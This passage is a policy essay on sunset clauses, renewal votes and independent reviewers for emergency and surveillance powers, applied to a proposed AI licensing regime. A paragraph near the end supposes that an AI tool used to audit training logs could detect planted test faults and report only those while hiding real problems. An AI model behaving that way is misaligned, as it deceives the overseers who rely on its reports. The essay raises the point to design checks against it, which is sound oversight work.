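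A rising majority only helps if officials cannot get much the same powers under an easier law. When COVID-19 reached South Africa, the government declared a national state of disaster rather than a state of emergency, using a 2002 statute that lets a minister extend it a month at a time. It lasted just over two years, and the Assembly never needed a 60 percent vote to extend it.

The larger difficulty for AI is that Ackerman designed the rule for the panic after an attack, which should fade, whereas the danger from AI might grow while the controls are in force. An 80 percent threshold would let just over a fifth of legislators end a justified halt, or demand unrelated favours for keeping it. A rising majority makes more sense for the parts of a regime that are most open to abuse. A legislature could require 60 percent to keep a national AI project's monopoly, and a simple majority to keep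 a rule that companies report large training runs.

### A default for a central AI regime

For a licensing authority with the power to stop large training runs, the default might read as follows:

1. The authority's power to refuse or stop a training run ends after two years unless the legislature passes a law continuing it, for at most two years at a time.
2. Renewal takes the votes of more than half of all members in each chamber, so that absences count against the power.
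3. The legislature votes on renewal in the last four months of the term, separately from any other bill, and can amend the proposal.
4. No president, minister or agency can extend the power.
5. If the legislature does not renew the power, the limits loosen on a fixed schedule and then end.

The first four rules respond to the British, European and American cases. A two-year term is a compromise. If each vote had a 5 percent chance of failing, the chance that a halt ends within thirty years would be 79 percent with annual votes and 54 percent with votes every two years. In many countries, a later legislature can change rules set by ordinary law by simple majority, so the stricter majority might need a constitutional basis.

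The fifth rule exists because an abrupt end could release the development that the regime was meant to prevent. If the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose ended overnight, when some companies could already run 10²⁷, the largest permitted run would grow a thousandfold. Every company would then have a reason to start at once for fear that its rivals would. Legislators who expected this would probably renew almost anything, so the threat of a sudden end would protect the regime, much as the gap in the EU's permission helped to bring that permission back.

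A staged wind-down could keep the limit at 10²⁴ for the first six months after a failed renewal, then raise it tenfold every six months until it reached 10²⁷ after a year and a half. The limit would end six months later. Reporting and inspection could last until then, so that regulators could see what each step had made possible. On the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, better algorithms would add a factor of about 1.7 every half-year, so each tenfold step would be equivalent to about 17 times as much computing. That is still fast, but it leaves time to notice a problem and pass a new law.

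Governments have used wind-downs before. The National Emergencies Act let officials keep their powers under existing emergencies for two years. In Texas, an agency that the legislature does not renew normally has a year to close down. These cases show that a wind-down is legally workable, but neither involved a danger that might grow as the controls came off, so they don't show that a wind-down would be safe for AI.

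A wind-down also helps answer the objection that legislatures are too slow for AI. The EU took about seven and a half months to get from the Commission's proposal to the revived permission. In that time, algorithmic progress at its trend rate would roughly halve the computing needed for a given level of capability. But the law was in force within 29 days of the Council adopting its text in July. With a wind-down, a legislature that let an AI regime lapse by accident could leave the same four-month gap as the EU and still restore the ceiling before it began to rise.

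Slow legislatures are a bigger problem while the regime is running. Over a two-year term, the same trend cuts the cost of reaching a given capability to about a ninth, so a ceiling set at the start may be badly out of date by the next vote. Legislators could let the authority adjust the ceiling within limits set by law, and still decide themselves whether the power should exist. This would give the authority some discretion, but asking a parliament to reset a technical threshold every few months would probably produce more debates like the British ones.

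A wind-down also has drawbacks. It keeps staff and inspectors in place for up to two more years, during which they can campaign for the power's return. Legislators may also find it easy to refuse renewal when the effects will fall on their successors. If the authority could decide when each stage began, it could delay the end indefinitely, so the dates must not depend on its approval.

People who think that unrestricted AI development would probably be fatal will object that a slower release still ends the restrictions. They might prefer tacit renewal, where the regime continues unless a simple majority votes to end it, which it could do at any time. The choice depends on which mistake would be harder to undo. If a regime lapses too early, someone may build or publish a dangerous system that nobody can recall. If it continues too long, the people who run it may become too powerful to remove.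 The argument for tacit renewal is strongest for a licensing authority that answers to courts and leaves several companies in business, because keeping that kind of regime too long looks easier to correct. It is much weaker for a national project with a monopoly on the most capable systems.

If an international limit lapses by default in one major country, that could release the others from it too. Some treaties handle this by having their members decide together. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ran for 25 years and then required its members to decide whether to continue it for fixed periods or indefinitely. In 1995, at the first opportunity, they removed the end date by choosing to continue it indefinitely.

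A national project is the hardest to end by default. Companies can start doing what a prohibition had forbidden once it lapses, but a project whose authority lapses still has its data centres, staff and trained models, and someone has to wind these down or hand them over. The law could cut off the project's money on the same date, much like the US limit on army funding. That might work while the project still needed the legislature to pay for chips and electricity, so the end date would have to come before the project had built anything that let it operate without that money.

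## How narrow the power is

When the EU's scanning permission lapsed in April 2026, the rest of EU privacy law did not change. Members of the European Parliament could refuse to renew the permission without giving up anything else. Many temporary powers are part of a much larger package, so legislators who dislike one part have to weigh it against the rest.

### Why a narrow power is easier to lose

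Suppose a temporary law does nothing except let the health ministry collect phone-location records. Only one office in the ministry and a few phone companies will have organised work around it, so few people will campaign to keep it. If the law also pays for extra nurses and lets courts hold hearings by video, hospitals and judges will want parliament to renew it, even though most of them don't care about phone records.

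The effects of ending a narrow power are also easy to describe. Legislators know what would stop on 1 July and can ask what officials have learned from the records so far. A minister defending a broad law can warn that the country would lose its defences against the epidemic, a claim that is much harder to check.

Legislators can also vote on a narrow power by itself. Bundling removes that choice by putting a doubtful power in a law that legislators need to pass. Suppose a member values the nurses and court hearings at 20 points and thinks the phone-records power does 2 points of harm. The member would reject the power alone but vote for the package, which is still worth 18 points. If most members think this way, parliament will keep renewing a power that most of them oppose. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that supporters of Section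 702, which had lapsed in June, wanted to renew it through the annual defence bill.

A narrow power can also be easy to restore. From 1689, Parliament passed acts suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. Each act had an end date, and up to 1777 they lasted five months on average, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020). The suspensions ended, but Parliament passed another whenever it wanted one.

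### The PATRIOT Act's temporary provisions

The PATRIOT Act of 2001 had 16 sections that were due to end on 31 December 2005. Congress could not agree on a renewal in time, so it passed two extensions of about five weeks each. Yeh and Doyle explain in *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005 (H.R. 3199)* that the law Congress passed in March 2006 made 14 of the 16 permanent. Some of the 14 were quite technical. One, listed in a Congressional Research Service summary, let investigators seize stored voicemail with an ordinary warrant instead of a wiretap order.

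Congress gave the other two sections, on roving wiretaps and business records, a new end date of 31 December 2009. It set the same date for the "lone wolf" power, which it had added in 2004. The table compares what each power allowed with the law since March 2020, based on *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021).

| Power | What it allowed | The law since the lapse |
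|---|---|---|
| Roving wiretaps (Section 206) | If a suspect might be evading surveillance, a court could order phone companies, landlords and others to help without naming them in advance | The order must specify who has to help |
| Business records (Section 215) | Officials could obtain an order for "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation | Officials can get records only from common carriers, hotels and similar businesses, storage firms and vehicle rental firms, and need specific facts linking the person to a foreign power |
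| Lone wolf (Section 6001) | Officials could get an order against a foreigner engaged in international terrorism without showing a link to a foreign group | Officials must show the link |

The lone wolf power grew out of the FBI's failure to search a laptop in August 2001. The laptop belonged to Zacarias Moussaoui, a French national whom agents suspected of planning an attack with an airliner. The FBI concluded that it could not show he was working for a foreign power, so it never asked the court for a warrant. Critics of the new power argued that existing law would have allowed the search.

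In December 2009 Congress extended all three powers for two months in a defence spending act. It then extended them three more times, eventually to 1 June 2015. In June 2013 the press began reporting on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, which showed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The dispute over Section 215 delayed the renewal of all three powers, and they lapsed.

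The lapse lasted one day. Congress then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored the powers until December 2019 but required each demand for records to identify a particular person, account, address or device. Officials could no longer ask for everything from one phone company or one postal district. In terrorism cases, they could still obtain the records of a suspect's contacts and of the people those contacts had called. The gap was too short to matter much, but the approaching end date gave opponents of bulk collection a chance to narrow the power.

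In late 2019 Congress extended the powers by another three months, this time in a stopgap spending law. On 11 March 2020 the House passed a longer renewal that would have ended the phone-records programme and barred officials from using Section 215 to track phones. The powers lapsed on 15 March, before the Senate acted. The Senate passed a different version in May and the House asked for negotiations on 1 June, but the renewal went no further. *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020) describes the lapse as lost in the rush of pandemic legislation, although the government had for years called these powers critical. Congress had restored none of them by March 2021, when Liu was writing, and does not appear to have done so since. Savings clauses let officials keep using the powers in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

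The three powers that ended were not all narrow. Section 215 covered "any tangible thing", which is about as broad as a power over records can be, while Congress made the narrower voicemail power permanent. Congress had picked out the three as especially controversial and kept them separate from the rest of the Act, so legislators could argue about them for months in 2020 without putting the 14 permanent sections at risk. The case is better evidence that separate votes help powers expire than that narrowness does, but the evidence for separate votes is also limited, because legislators already had doubts about these three.

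Bundling also worked against the people who wanted to keep the powers. Section 215 was much more controversial than roving wiretaps, which Congress had allowed in ordinary criminal cases since 1986. A separate bill on roving wiretaps might have passed in 2020. Because the three powers shared an end date and a bill, the disagreement over Section 215 caused the other two to expire as well.

### The Coronavirus Act

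The United Kingdom's Parliament rushed the Coronavirus Act into law on 25 March 2020. Most of its provisions had a two-year limit. Ministers could act on each one separately, by ending it early if both Houses approved, suspending it and later reviving it, or extending it by up to six months at a time.

MPs had a much cruder choice, a vote every six months on whether all the remaining temporary provisions should continue. According to a briefing by CVRO (2021), a research project on pandemic law, the Conservative MP David Davis warned before the Act passed that the review would be a "rubber stamp" because MPs would have to accept bad provisions along with good ones. Fowler (2021) reports in *Coronavirus Act renewal* that MPs voted to continue the provisions by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 the following March. The Speaker allowed no amendments either time, fearing that they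 would make the legal effect of the vote unclear. A Commons committee later criticised these "take it or leave it" motions, in a summary reprinted in the Institute of Licensing's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act* (2022).

Ministers still ended 20 provisions early, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Two Monthly Report on the status on the non-devolved provisions* (2022):

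- In December 2020 they ended temporary changes to mental health law in England.
- In July 2021 they ended twelve more provisions, including emergency leave for volunteers and changes to councils' duties to provide care.
- In December 2021 they ended seven provisions and parts of an eighth. These included powers to close schools, ban gatherings and control people who might be infectious, and a power to relax the time limits on urgent surveillance warrants.

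Ministers had never used several of these powers. Fowler thinks they also gave some up to reassure MPs before the six-monthly votes. If so, the votes had some effect even though MPs always approved the whole package, because ministers could drop a provision without losing the rest.

In February 2022, 20 temporary provisions of the UK's Coronavirus Act remained. The government planned to let 16 expire on 24 March and move the other four into other laws, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Coronavirus Act 2020* (2022). It extended those four, plus a sick-pay rule that Northern Ireland asked to keep. Three of the four concerned remote court hearings, which Parliament then made permanent. The fourth let coroners hold inquests into COVID-19 deaths without a jury, and Parliament put it into a new law for at least two more years. The last of the Act's temporary provisions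 ended on 24 September 2022, according to a minister's statement in Christopher Chope's *Chris Wants To Know Why The Coronavirus Act Has Been Extended*. Permanent provisions remained, including cover for clinical negligence claims.

The remote-hearing powers show why the number of people who rely on a power matters. They were narrowly written, but by June 2022 the courts were using them for about 7,000 hearings a week. Ending them would have disrupted the work of judges and lawyers all over the country. No comparable group depended on the power to close schools, since the government had used guidance instead.

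The Act's record looks better than it was, because ministers will easily give up a narrow power if they can do the same thing under a broader one. They had imposed lockdowns, compulsory face coverings and self-isolation under the broader Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Fowler found that only 26 of the 513 sets of pandemic regulations laid before Parliament by October 2021 used the Coronavirus Act. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Coronavirus Act 2020 (Early Expiry) (No. 2) Regulations* (2021) shows that the government dropped the Coronavirus Act's power over gatherings partly because it had been using the 1984 Act to restrict them.

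### Dividing an AI regime into separate powers

A law creating a central AI regime could give each of its main powers a separate end date and renewal vote. Legislators could then keep the powers they thought necessary and let the rest expire.

| Power | What the authority could do | Possible term |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Require notice of large training runs and inspect data centres | Four years, with a vote every two |
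| Licensing | Refuse or stop a run that fails stated safety conditions | Two years |
| Ban on private training | Reserve the largest runs for a public project | One year |
| Seizure of computing power | Take control of named data centres or stocks of chips, with compensation | Six months |

The terms are shortest for the powers that would be most dangerous in the wrong hands. Each vote on reporting would extend that power to four years from the vote, so it would last through the two-year wind-down after licensing ended. Companies also need some certainty about the rules. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Coronavirus Act 2020 Two Years On* (2022) records a similar argument from Sajid Javid, then health secretary, that monthly votes would have made it harder to recruit nurses to a temporary register.

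Voting on each power separately makes it more likely that at least one will end. If each of the four powers had an independent 10 percent chance of failing at its first vote, all four would survive about 66 percent of the time. A single vote on the whole package, with the same chance of failure, would preserve all four 90 percent of the time. The votes would not be fully independent, since a frightened legislature would probably renew everything, but some members might support inspections and still oppose a public monopoly.

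The powers also depend on one another. A licensing authority that had lost its power to inspect data centres could punish the companies that reported their training runs but miss those that hid them. The law should therefore prevent the other powers from outlasting the power to require reporting. If the power to seize chips lapsed, the government would still hold the chips it had taken, so the law would have to require their return by a fixed date.

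One power could also replace another, as the 1984 Act did in the pandemic. If the ban on private training lapsed, a licensing authority could continue it in practice by refusing every application. To prevent this, the law could allow refusals only when applicants fail to meet published safety conditions, and let companies appeal to a court.

Separate end dates don't guarantee separate votes, because a later legislature could renew all four powers in one spending bill, much as Congress did with the three surveillance powers in 2009. Legislators should at least be able to end each power themselves, which British MPs could not do under the Coronavirus Act.

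### Why AI powers are hard to keep narrow

A roving wiretap affects the people under surveillance and those who talk to them. A limit on training AI affects much more, because one general-purpose model can write software, help design drugs and plan military operations. Exemptions would reduce the number of people affected, but a model trained under a medical exemption might be as dangerous as any other, and a defence exemption would let the government build models it forbids everyone else to build. Narrowing the limit would make it easier to give up, but might also leave it too weak to prevent a catastrophe.

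A broad power could also be easier to end in one respect, because more people would oppose it. People under secret surveillance seldom know enough to object, whereas AI companies and their customers would know how a training limit was hurting them. But companies that already held licences might want to keep the system if it shut out new competitors. A national project could gain even stronger supporters once the army, hospitals and tax offices relied on its models.

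Definitions can also widen without a vote. The NSA's bulk collection rested on the claim that millions of phone records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. The programme ran under Section 215 from 2006, and Congress narrowed the wording only in 2015, after a leak. An AI authority could stretch "training run" to cover small changes to existing models, and then everyday use of those models.

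The reach of a threshold based on computing power changes as technology improves, even though such a threshold looks more precise. Suppose a training run at the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations proposed by Scher and colleagues costs $1 million, and the price of computing halves every two years. After ten years the same run would cost about $31,000, so the ceiling would restrict many more universities and small firms. Better algorithms would also let developers build more dangerous models below the ceiling. Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computing power when it runs, which a limit on training doesn't count.

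Lowering the ceiling would deal with better algorithms but make the power broader. To keep up with the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the ceiling would have to fall to 10²² operations in a little over four years. It would then prohibit every run that originally needed only approval. If the authority could adjust the ceiling itself, the law could set a floor of 10²³ for the first two-year term, which just matches the trend, and require a new vote to go lower. Legislators would then at least know how much broader the power had become before they renewed it.

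## Who reviews the power

Separate votes on each power help only if legislators can judge whether each one is still needed. When officials use a power in secret, an independent reviewer who has read the agency's files can give legislators a second opinion.

### What a reviewer needs

Britain has used reviewers of this kind since the 1970s. In November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act, whose powers would lapse unless both Houses regularly renewed them. In 1977, ministers commissioned an outside review to reassure people who worried about civil liberties. David Anderson, a barrister who was then Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, recounts this history in *Independent Review of Terrorism Laws* (2014). He argues that ministers who accept a reviewer can no longer easily dismiss critics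 with "If you had seen what I have seen", because the reviewer has seen it too.

That argument depends on access to secret material. In 2012 a parliamentary committee asked Anderson whether civil courts needed a new procedure for hearing secret evidence. The first official briefings did not answer his questions, and he told the committee he could not judge whether officials were being too cautious or had no good evidence. The government then let him read all the secret material in seven cases. He concluded that a few cases did need the procedure, but that judges should decide when to use it. Parliament changed the bill accordingly, after debates in which members referred to his evidence 87 times. Lord McDonald, who oversaw Britain's 2011 review of detention without charge and other powers, also saw every document he asked for.

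The agency that uses a power should not choose its reviewer or control the reviewer's budget. Britain is weaker on this point because ministers choose the reviewer, now from a panel's list of candidates, and they alone decide whether to grant a second term. Anderson worked from a room in the Home Office, the interior ministry whose powers he was reviewing. He thinks the surest protection is for reviewers to work part-time and keep an independent profession. When the Home Office offered him the job, he was representing an alleged former associate of Osama bin Laden.

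A report also has to arrive before the vote, and the government has to answer it. In 2012 the Home Office took about nine months to reply to one of Anderson's reports, and it answered 140 pages with nine. Britain set no deadline for such replies. Lord Norton, a constitutional scholar, supports requiring a reviewer's report to the legislature whenever a sunset clause allows renewal, in his foreword to the study by Molloy and colleagues.

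Finally, the reviewer must be free to say that a power should end. Ministers told the first British reviewer, Lord Shackleton, to accept "the continuing need for legislation against terrorism" and assess how well it worked. Later reviewers often reported that the police had used their powers carefully and lawfully, which does not show that the police needed them. A purely descriptive report can still give other people useful evidence. Shackleton, for example, persuaded the government to publish quarterly statistics. But legislators must then judge for themselves whether the power is necessary, usually without seeing the secret files.

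### India's anti-terrorism law

India's Terrorist and Disruptive Activities (Prevention) Act, known as TADA, was in force from 1985 to 1995. It let the police hold suspects for long periods without charge and let courts accept confessions made to senior police officers.

India's National Human Rights Commission, a public body that began work in October 1993, started receiving complaints about TADA within weeks. According to its *Annual Report 1994-95*, it summoned senior officials from the central and state governments to explain how they were applying the law. In June 1994 the Commission's chair, Ranganath Misra, said he had serious doubts about the Act and might ask the Supreme Court to reconsider a ruling that had upheld it. By August, members of the Lok Sabha (1994), the lower house of parliament, were citing Misra's remarks as they pressed the government over the law.

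On 20 February 1995, Misra wrote to every member of parliament recommending that they not renew TADA, which was due to expire that May. He called it "incompatible with our cultural traditions, legal history and treaty obligations" and added that the Commission could hardly protect human rights while the law remained in force. Parliament did not renew the law, and it expired on 23 May.

Of the two cases, this one is better evidence for the power of review. Misra gave a clear recommendation to everyone who had a vote, three months before the deadline, and the law ended within a year of his first public criticism. But the insurgency in Punjab, the main reason for the original law, had largely ended by then, and the governing Congress party had recently lost several state elections. Many other groups were also campaigning against TADA, and the Commission itself shares the credit with them. Misra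 may have made the difference, but the record cannot show that parliament would have renewed the law without him.

The government had not given up on the powers either. It proposed a new criminal law bill, which Amnesty International's *Open letter to members of parliament* (1995) warned would keep many of TADA's provisions. In 2000 the Commission opposed another anti-terrorism bill, but the government introduced similar measures by ordinance in 2001, as Governance Now's *Toothless and tame* recounts. The Commission objected again that November, in its *Text to NHRC Opinion on Prevention Of Terrorism Ordinance, 2001* (2001). By then the September 11 attacks had made governments much less willing to listen to such advice.

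### Britain's exclusion power

The Prevention of Terrorism Act also let the home secretary ban people, including British citizens, from Great Britain, Northern Ireland or the whole United Kingdom, if satisfied that they had been involved in terrorism connected with Northern Ireland. People under these exclusion orders could not see the evidence against them or appeal to a court, as the opposition MP Barry Sheerman complained in Parliament (Hansard, 1989).

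Four reviewers gave advice on whether to keep it:

| Reviewer | Advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Jellicoe, 1983 | Keep the power | Parliament kept it |
| Sir Cyril Philips, 1985 | End it | Parliament kept it |
| Viscount Colville, twice in 1987 | End it | The government refused, and Parliament re-enacted the power in 1989 |
| John Rowe, five annual reports up to 1998 | Keep it | It lapsed in March 1998 |

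Colville accepted that exclusion probably disrupted terrorists' supplies and communications, but he wanted it to end because he was "not convinced that the ends justify these means". The government answered his first recommendation in July 1987 with a short statement that ending the power would not be wise (Hansard, 1987). It kept the power for more than ten years after Colville's advice and about thirteen years after Philips's.

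The power eventually lapsed against the advice of the reviewer then in office. Rowe called exclusion orders "a useful part of the prevention of terrorism machinery", even after the home secretary, Jack Straw, had announced that he was inclined to let the power lapse. Straw told MPs that he did not set Rowe's views aside lightly, but that ministers had to make their own proposals to Parliament (Hansard, 1998).

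By then, both the politics and the security situation had changed. Labour had won the election of May 1997, and the IRA had renewed its ceasefire in July. Straw's confidential minute to the prime minister that October, *Reform of the Prevention of Terrorism Legislation and Future of Exclusion Orders* (1997), proposed revoking the remaining orders if the ceasefire held, and the Ministry of Defence agreed. The government also had few orders left to give up. According to Straw's statement in Hansard (1997), the number in force had fallen from 248 in 1982 to 22 when he took office. He revoked the last 12 on the day of the statement.

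Colville's reports probably had some effect, but only after a long delay and with help from other events. Labour voted against renewing the Act every year from 1983 to 1995, so its opposition began before either Philips or Colville reported. Their advice made that position more respectable. Sheerman quoted Colville at length in 1989. Eight years later Straw, who as home secretary had just overruled another reviewer, cited Colville in support of his decision. He repeated Colville's description of the power as "draconian" and pointed out that Colville had given his advice while terrorist attacks were continuing.

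In the same statement, Straw announced plans to replace the rest of the Act with permanent anti-terrorism powers. Parliament passed these in 2000 without the exclusion power.

### Reviewers who help a power survive

Anderson warns that review can act as a "veil" as well as expose how a power is used. In 2011 a judge refused to hear a challenge to a police power to question travellers at ports without suspicion, partly because the annual reports of Anderson's predecessor, Lord Carlile, had confirmed that the power was needed. Carlile had also given qualified support to detaining foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely, which the country's highest court later found incompatible with human rights law.

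Legislators learn much from a reviewer's endorsement only if the reviewer would probably have objected to an unnecessary power. Suppose legislators think there is a 50 percent chance that a power is needed. If the reviewer endorses 95 percent of needed powers and 90 percent of unneeded ones, an endorsement should raise their estimate to only 51 percent. If the reviewer instead endorses 30 percent of unneeded powers, an endorsement should raise it to 76 percent.

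Reviewers of security powers have a reason to be too willing to keep them. A reviewer who recommends ending a power will be blamed if an attack follows, while the harm from keeping an unneeded power falls on people the public seldom hears about.

Some reviewers resist this pressure, but the government doesn't act on their advice. Bret Walker, Australia's first Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, could summon witnesses and demand documents, and anyone who refused faced up to six months in prison. In December 2012 he advised parliament to end ASIO's unused power to detain people for questioning, because nobody had shown him even a hypothetical case that required it. The government released his report five months later, on the day of the federal budget, when journalists were busy covering the budget. A year after he submitted the report, the government had apparently not responded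 to any of its 21 recommendations.

Blackbourn and McGarrity report that parliament then extended the powers in 2014, told Walker's successor to review them again by September 2017, and scheduled a committee review for the following March. They argue that overlapping reviews will produce conflicting advice and let legislators pick whatever suits them. Parliament adopted only one of Walker's six proposals to limit the separate questioning power, but two that made the power easier to use or enforce. It repealed the detention power in 2020, eight years after he had advised it to.

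Even large reductions in police powers may owe little to reviewers. Between 2010 and 2012, Britain's coalition government repealed a widely used stop-and-search power and loosened several other anti-terrorism laws. Anderson had reason to claim some credit for his office, but he attributes the changes mainly to the two governing parties' election promises, with some help from court rulings. He later recommended that bans on terrorist groups lapse unless the government renewed them. The government rejected the idea. A later reviewer has made a similar proposal, according to a published government reply.

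### The US oversight board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a five-seat agency inside the US executive branch that checks whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy. In January 2014 a majority of its members concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had no sound legal basis and should end. Congress ended it in 2015. The board deserves some of the credit, although it began its inquiry only after Snowden's leaks had made the programme notorious.

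In January 2025 the White House dismissed the board's chair and two other members. One part-time member, Beth Williams, remained, according to the privacy group EPIC (2025). This left the board without a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act officially. For example, it could no longer issue a report on facial recognition at airports that it had worked on for several years, according to Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*.

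Williams was still the board's only member when Section 702 came up for renewal in 2026. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that she endorsed the surveillance power that April. No other member was left to write a dissent. Senator Ron Wyden objected that the president had illegally fired the other members and left only a former appointee of his own.

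Two of the dismissed members were still fighting their removal in court in November 2026 (James, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026). Their chances have probably worsened, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended legal protection against dismissal for the heads of independent agencies (Bureaucracy Times, *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off*, 2026).

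Section 702 lapsed in June despite Williams's endorsement, during a dispute over who should lead the intelligence agencies. Surveillance continued because a court had already approved it for another year, according to California Insider's *Spy Power Set to Lapse Amid Standoff Over Trump's Intel Pick*. Congress might have learned from the court's ruling how officials were using the power. But Rijo (2026) reports in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* that in late November, while Congress was still considering renewal, the government was 72 days late in releasing the ruling.

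### A reviewer for a central AI regime

Anderson did his job with one academic adviser and a junior official, and admits that he could not do justice to every topic. A capable lawyer can read a detention file, but judging whether an AI system is dangerous takes specialists, computing power and access to the system itself. The rules for a reviewer of the licensing authority described earlier might read as follows:

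1. The legislature appoints the reviewer by a two-thirds vote for a single six-year term and fixes the budget for the whole term. Only the legislature can remove the reviewer, and only for misconduct. A deputy takes over if the post falls vacant.
2. The reviewer employs technical staff, who can run their own tests on computers that the authority does not control.
3. The staff can examine every model the regime covers, including unreleased ones, and see all test results, including failed and abandoned tests. Withholding them is a crime.
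4. Eighteen months into each two-year term, the reviewer publishes a judgment on each power. It says whether the original danger persists, whether the power reduces it and whether a narrower power would do.
5. The authority answers every recommendation within six weeks, so that legislators have both documents before voting begins in the twentieth month.
6. If no report appears, the legislature can extend the powers for at most three months at a time.

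The last rule responds to what happened to the American board. If a power can be renewed without a report, a government that wants to keep it can gain by dismissing the reviewer. Under this rule, the government would face a vote every three months until it allowed a report. The legislature could still continue a necessary regime in the meantime, so a reviewer could not end it simply by refusing to report.

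In the United States, the reviewer might be safer inside the legislative branch. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, serves a fifteen-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them. Such an office could not grant or refuse licences, but a reviewer would not need that power.

The reviewer's judgment of the danger should include a probability and the evidence that would change it. Suppose the reviewer puts the chance that an unrestricted training run would cause a catastrophe within two years at 5 percent in one report and 1 percent in the next. Legislators can then ask what changed and decide whether the remaining risk justifies the regime. Some proposals would let an expert council decide when AI limits end, whereas this reviewer would only advise.

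### Whether outsiders could judge the danger

The people best able to assess advanced AI may work for the regime or its contractors, or hope to. A rule against taking such jobs for two years after leaving the reviewer's staff would reduce the temptation, but it would also put off good candidates. Anderson's solution, keeping an independent profession, worked because Britain had thousands of barristers who did not depend on the Home Office. If a national AI project employed most of its country's leading researchers, few would have that independence.

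Under a licensing system, the reviewer could also recruit from companies that the system restricts. These recruits would have a reason to understate the danger, and the authority's former staff would have a reason to overstate it. If the two groups published separate opinions, legislators could see where they agreed. If researchers who wanted the limits lifted still thought a model was dangerous, that would be much stronger evidence than the authority's own opinion.

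Secrecy is easier to justify when the evidence itself could do harm. The results of a test showing that a model can help someone make a biological weapon might include the instructions. The reviewer could publish the verdict and let a few legislators from rival parties read the rest, so the public would not have to trust one person. Even that may not be enough. The parliamentary committee that questioned Anderson in 2012 also wanted to know whether British court rulings on disclosing American secrets had harmed intelligence-sharing with the United States. It could not test the government's claims itself and admitted that it was "wholly dependent" on him. Anderson could investigate this by interviewing officials and prosecutors, but a conclusion that advanced AI had become safe might rest on technical work that only a handful of people could check.

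The reviewer might also need AI, since no human staff could read every log from a large training project. If the regime supplied that AI, the AI's errors or biases could enter the report unnoticed. The reviewer could instead use a model from another developer, or an older one that people understand better, though either might miss problems in a more advanced system.

Staff can test an AI assistant by planting known faults in the logs. If they plant 30 and it finds them all, it probably misses fewer than one in ten faults of that kind, because a system that missed one in ten would find all 30 only about 4 percent of the time. This assumes that the planted faults resemble the real ones. A system trained to favour the regime might recognise the planted faults and report only those. Staff should therefore check a random sample of logs by hand, and the law should let them refuse to give a verdict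 when they cannot test the tools they depend on.

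## Whether those who must renew the power disagree

A reviewer can advise ending a power, but legislators still have to refuse to renew it. A government with a loyal majority can renew almost anything, so refusal should be more common under divided government, when those who must consent disagree. But disagreement alone doesn't explain why a power lapses, because people who disagree about how broad it should be can often find a narrower version that they all prefer to none.

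### A bargaining model of renewal

Suppose again that a power's breadth lies on a line, this time from 0 (no power) to 1 (full power), and that the current power is at 0.8. Two chambers must both agree to renew it. One chamber's ideal is 0.3 and the other's is 0.7, and each prefers whichever outcome is closer to its ideal.

| Outcome | Distance from the 0.3 chamber's ideal | Distance from the 0.7 chamber's ideal |
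|---|---|---|
| Renewal at 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Lapse (0) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Narrower power at 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The 0.3 chamber would rather lose the power than keep it at 0.8, while the 0.7 chamber wants to renew it. If they can only vote yes or no, the power lapses. But the 0.3 chamber would accept anything below 0.6 rather than let the power lapse, and the 0.7 chamber would accept any version. If they can bargain, they should settle between 0.3 and 0.6.

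In this model, a power that legislators can amend lapses permanently only if a body that must consent to its renewal wants the power gone entirely. Otherwise, legislators who disagree should narrow the power, and a lapse means that bargaining has failed.

Oh's *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* develops a similar model for the US Congress. It centres on the people who decide whether a bill passes, including the president, the middle member of the House majority and the 60th senator, whose support a bill needs to overcome a filibuster. Oh argues that renewal depends on what the law would be without the temporary policy and whether these people could accept that, rather than on the policy itself. The details of the old law matter little because Oh counts even a heavily amended version as a renewal.

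### Canada, the United States in 2008 and Israel

Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 let judges compel people to answer questions about terrorism and let police arrest suspects to prevent an attack. Both powers were due to lapse in early 2007 unless each house of Parliament passed a resolution to extend them. The Conservative government at the time held a minority of seats in the House of Commons. On 27 February the Commons rejected a three-year extension by 159 votes to 124, and the powers lapsed.

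The Liberals, who had passed the Act when they were in government, voted against the extension. A Commons subcommittee had proposed keeping both powers with some changes, but the Act did not allow members to amend the resolution, so they had to either extend the powers unchanged or let them expire. Parliament restored the powers in 2013, after three earlier bills had failed and two years after the Conservatives had won a majority.

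The Protect America Act of August 2007 let US intelligence agencies collect the communications of people abroad without individual warrants. Congress gave it a six-month term and then extended it by 15 days. The president was a Republican and Democrats controlled both chambers. The two sides held similar views on the surveillance but disagreed about whether to protect phone companies from lawsuits over their help with an earlier, secret programme. The Senate passed a bill with this protection, and the House would not take it up.

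House Democratic leaders then proposed another 21 days of surveillance so that talks could continue. President Bush threatened to veto any further extension, and House Republicans, joined by some Democrats, voted the proposal down. The Act lapsed on 16 February 2008. Many of the power's strongest supporters had helped to end it because they expected a lapse to put pressure on the House. They also risked little, since surveillance that officials had already authorised could continue for up to a year. In July Congress passed a replacement that created Section 702, gave the phone companies their protection and gave judges a larger role.

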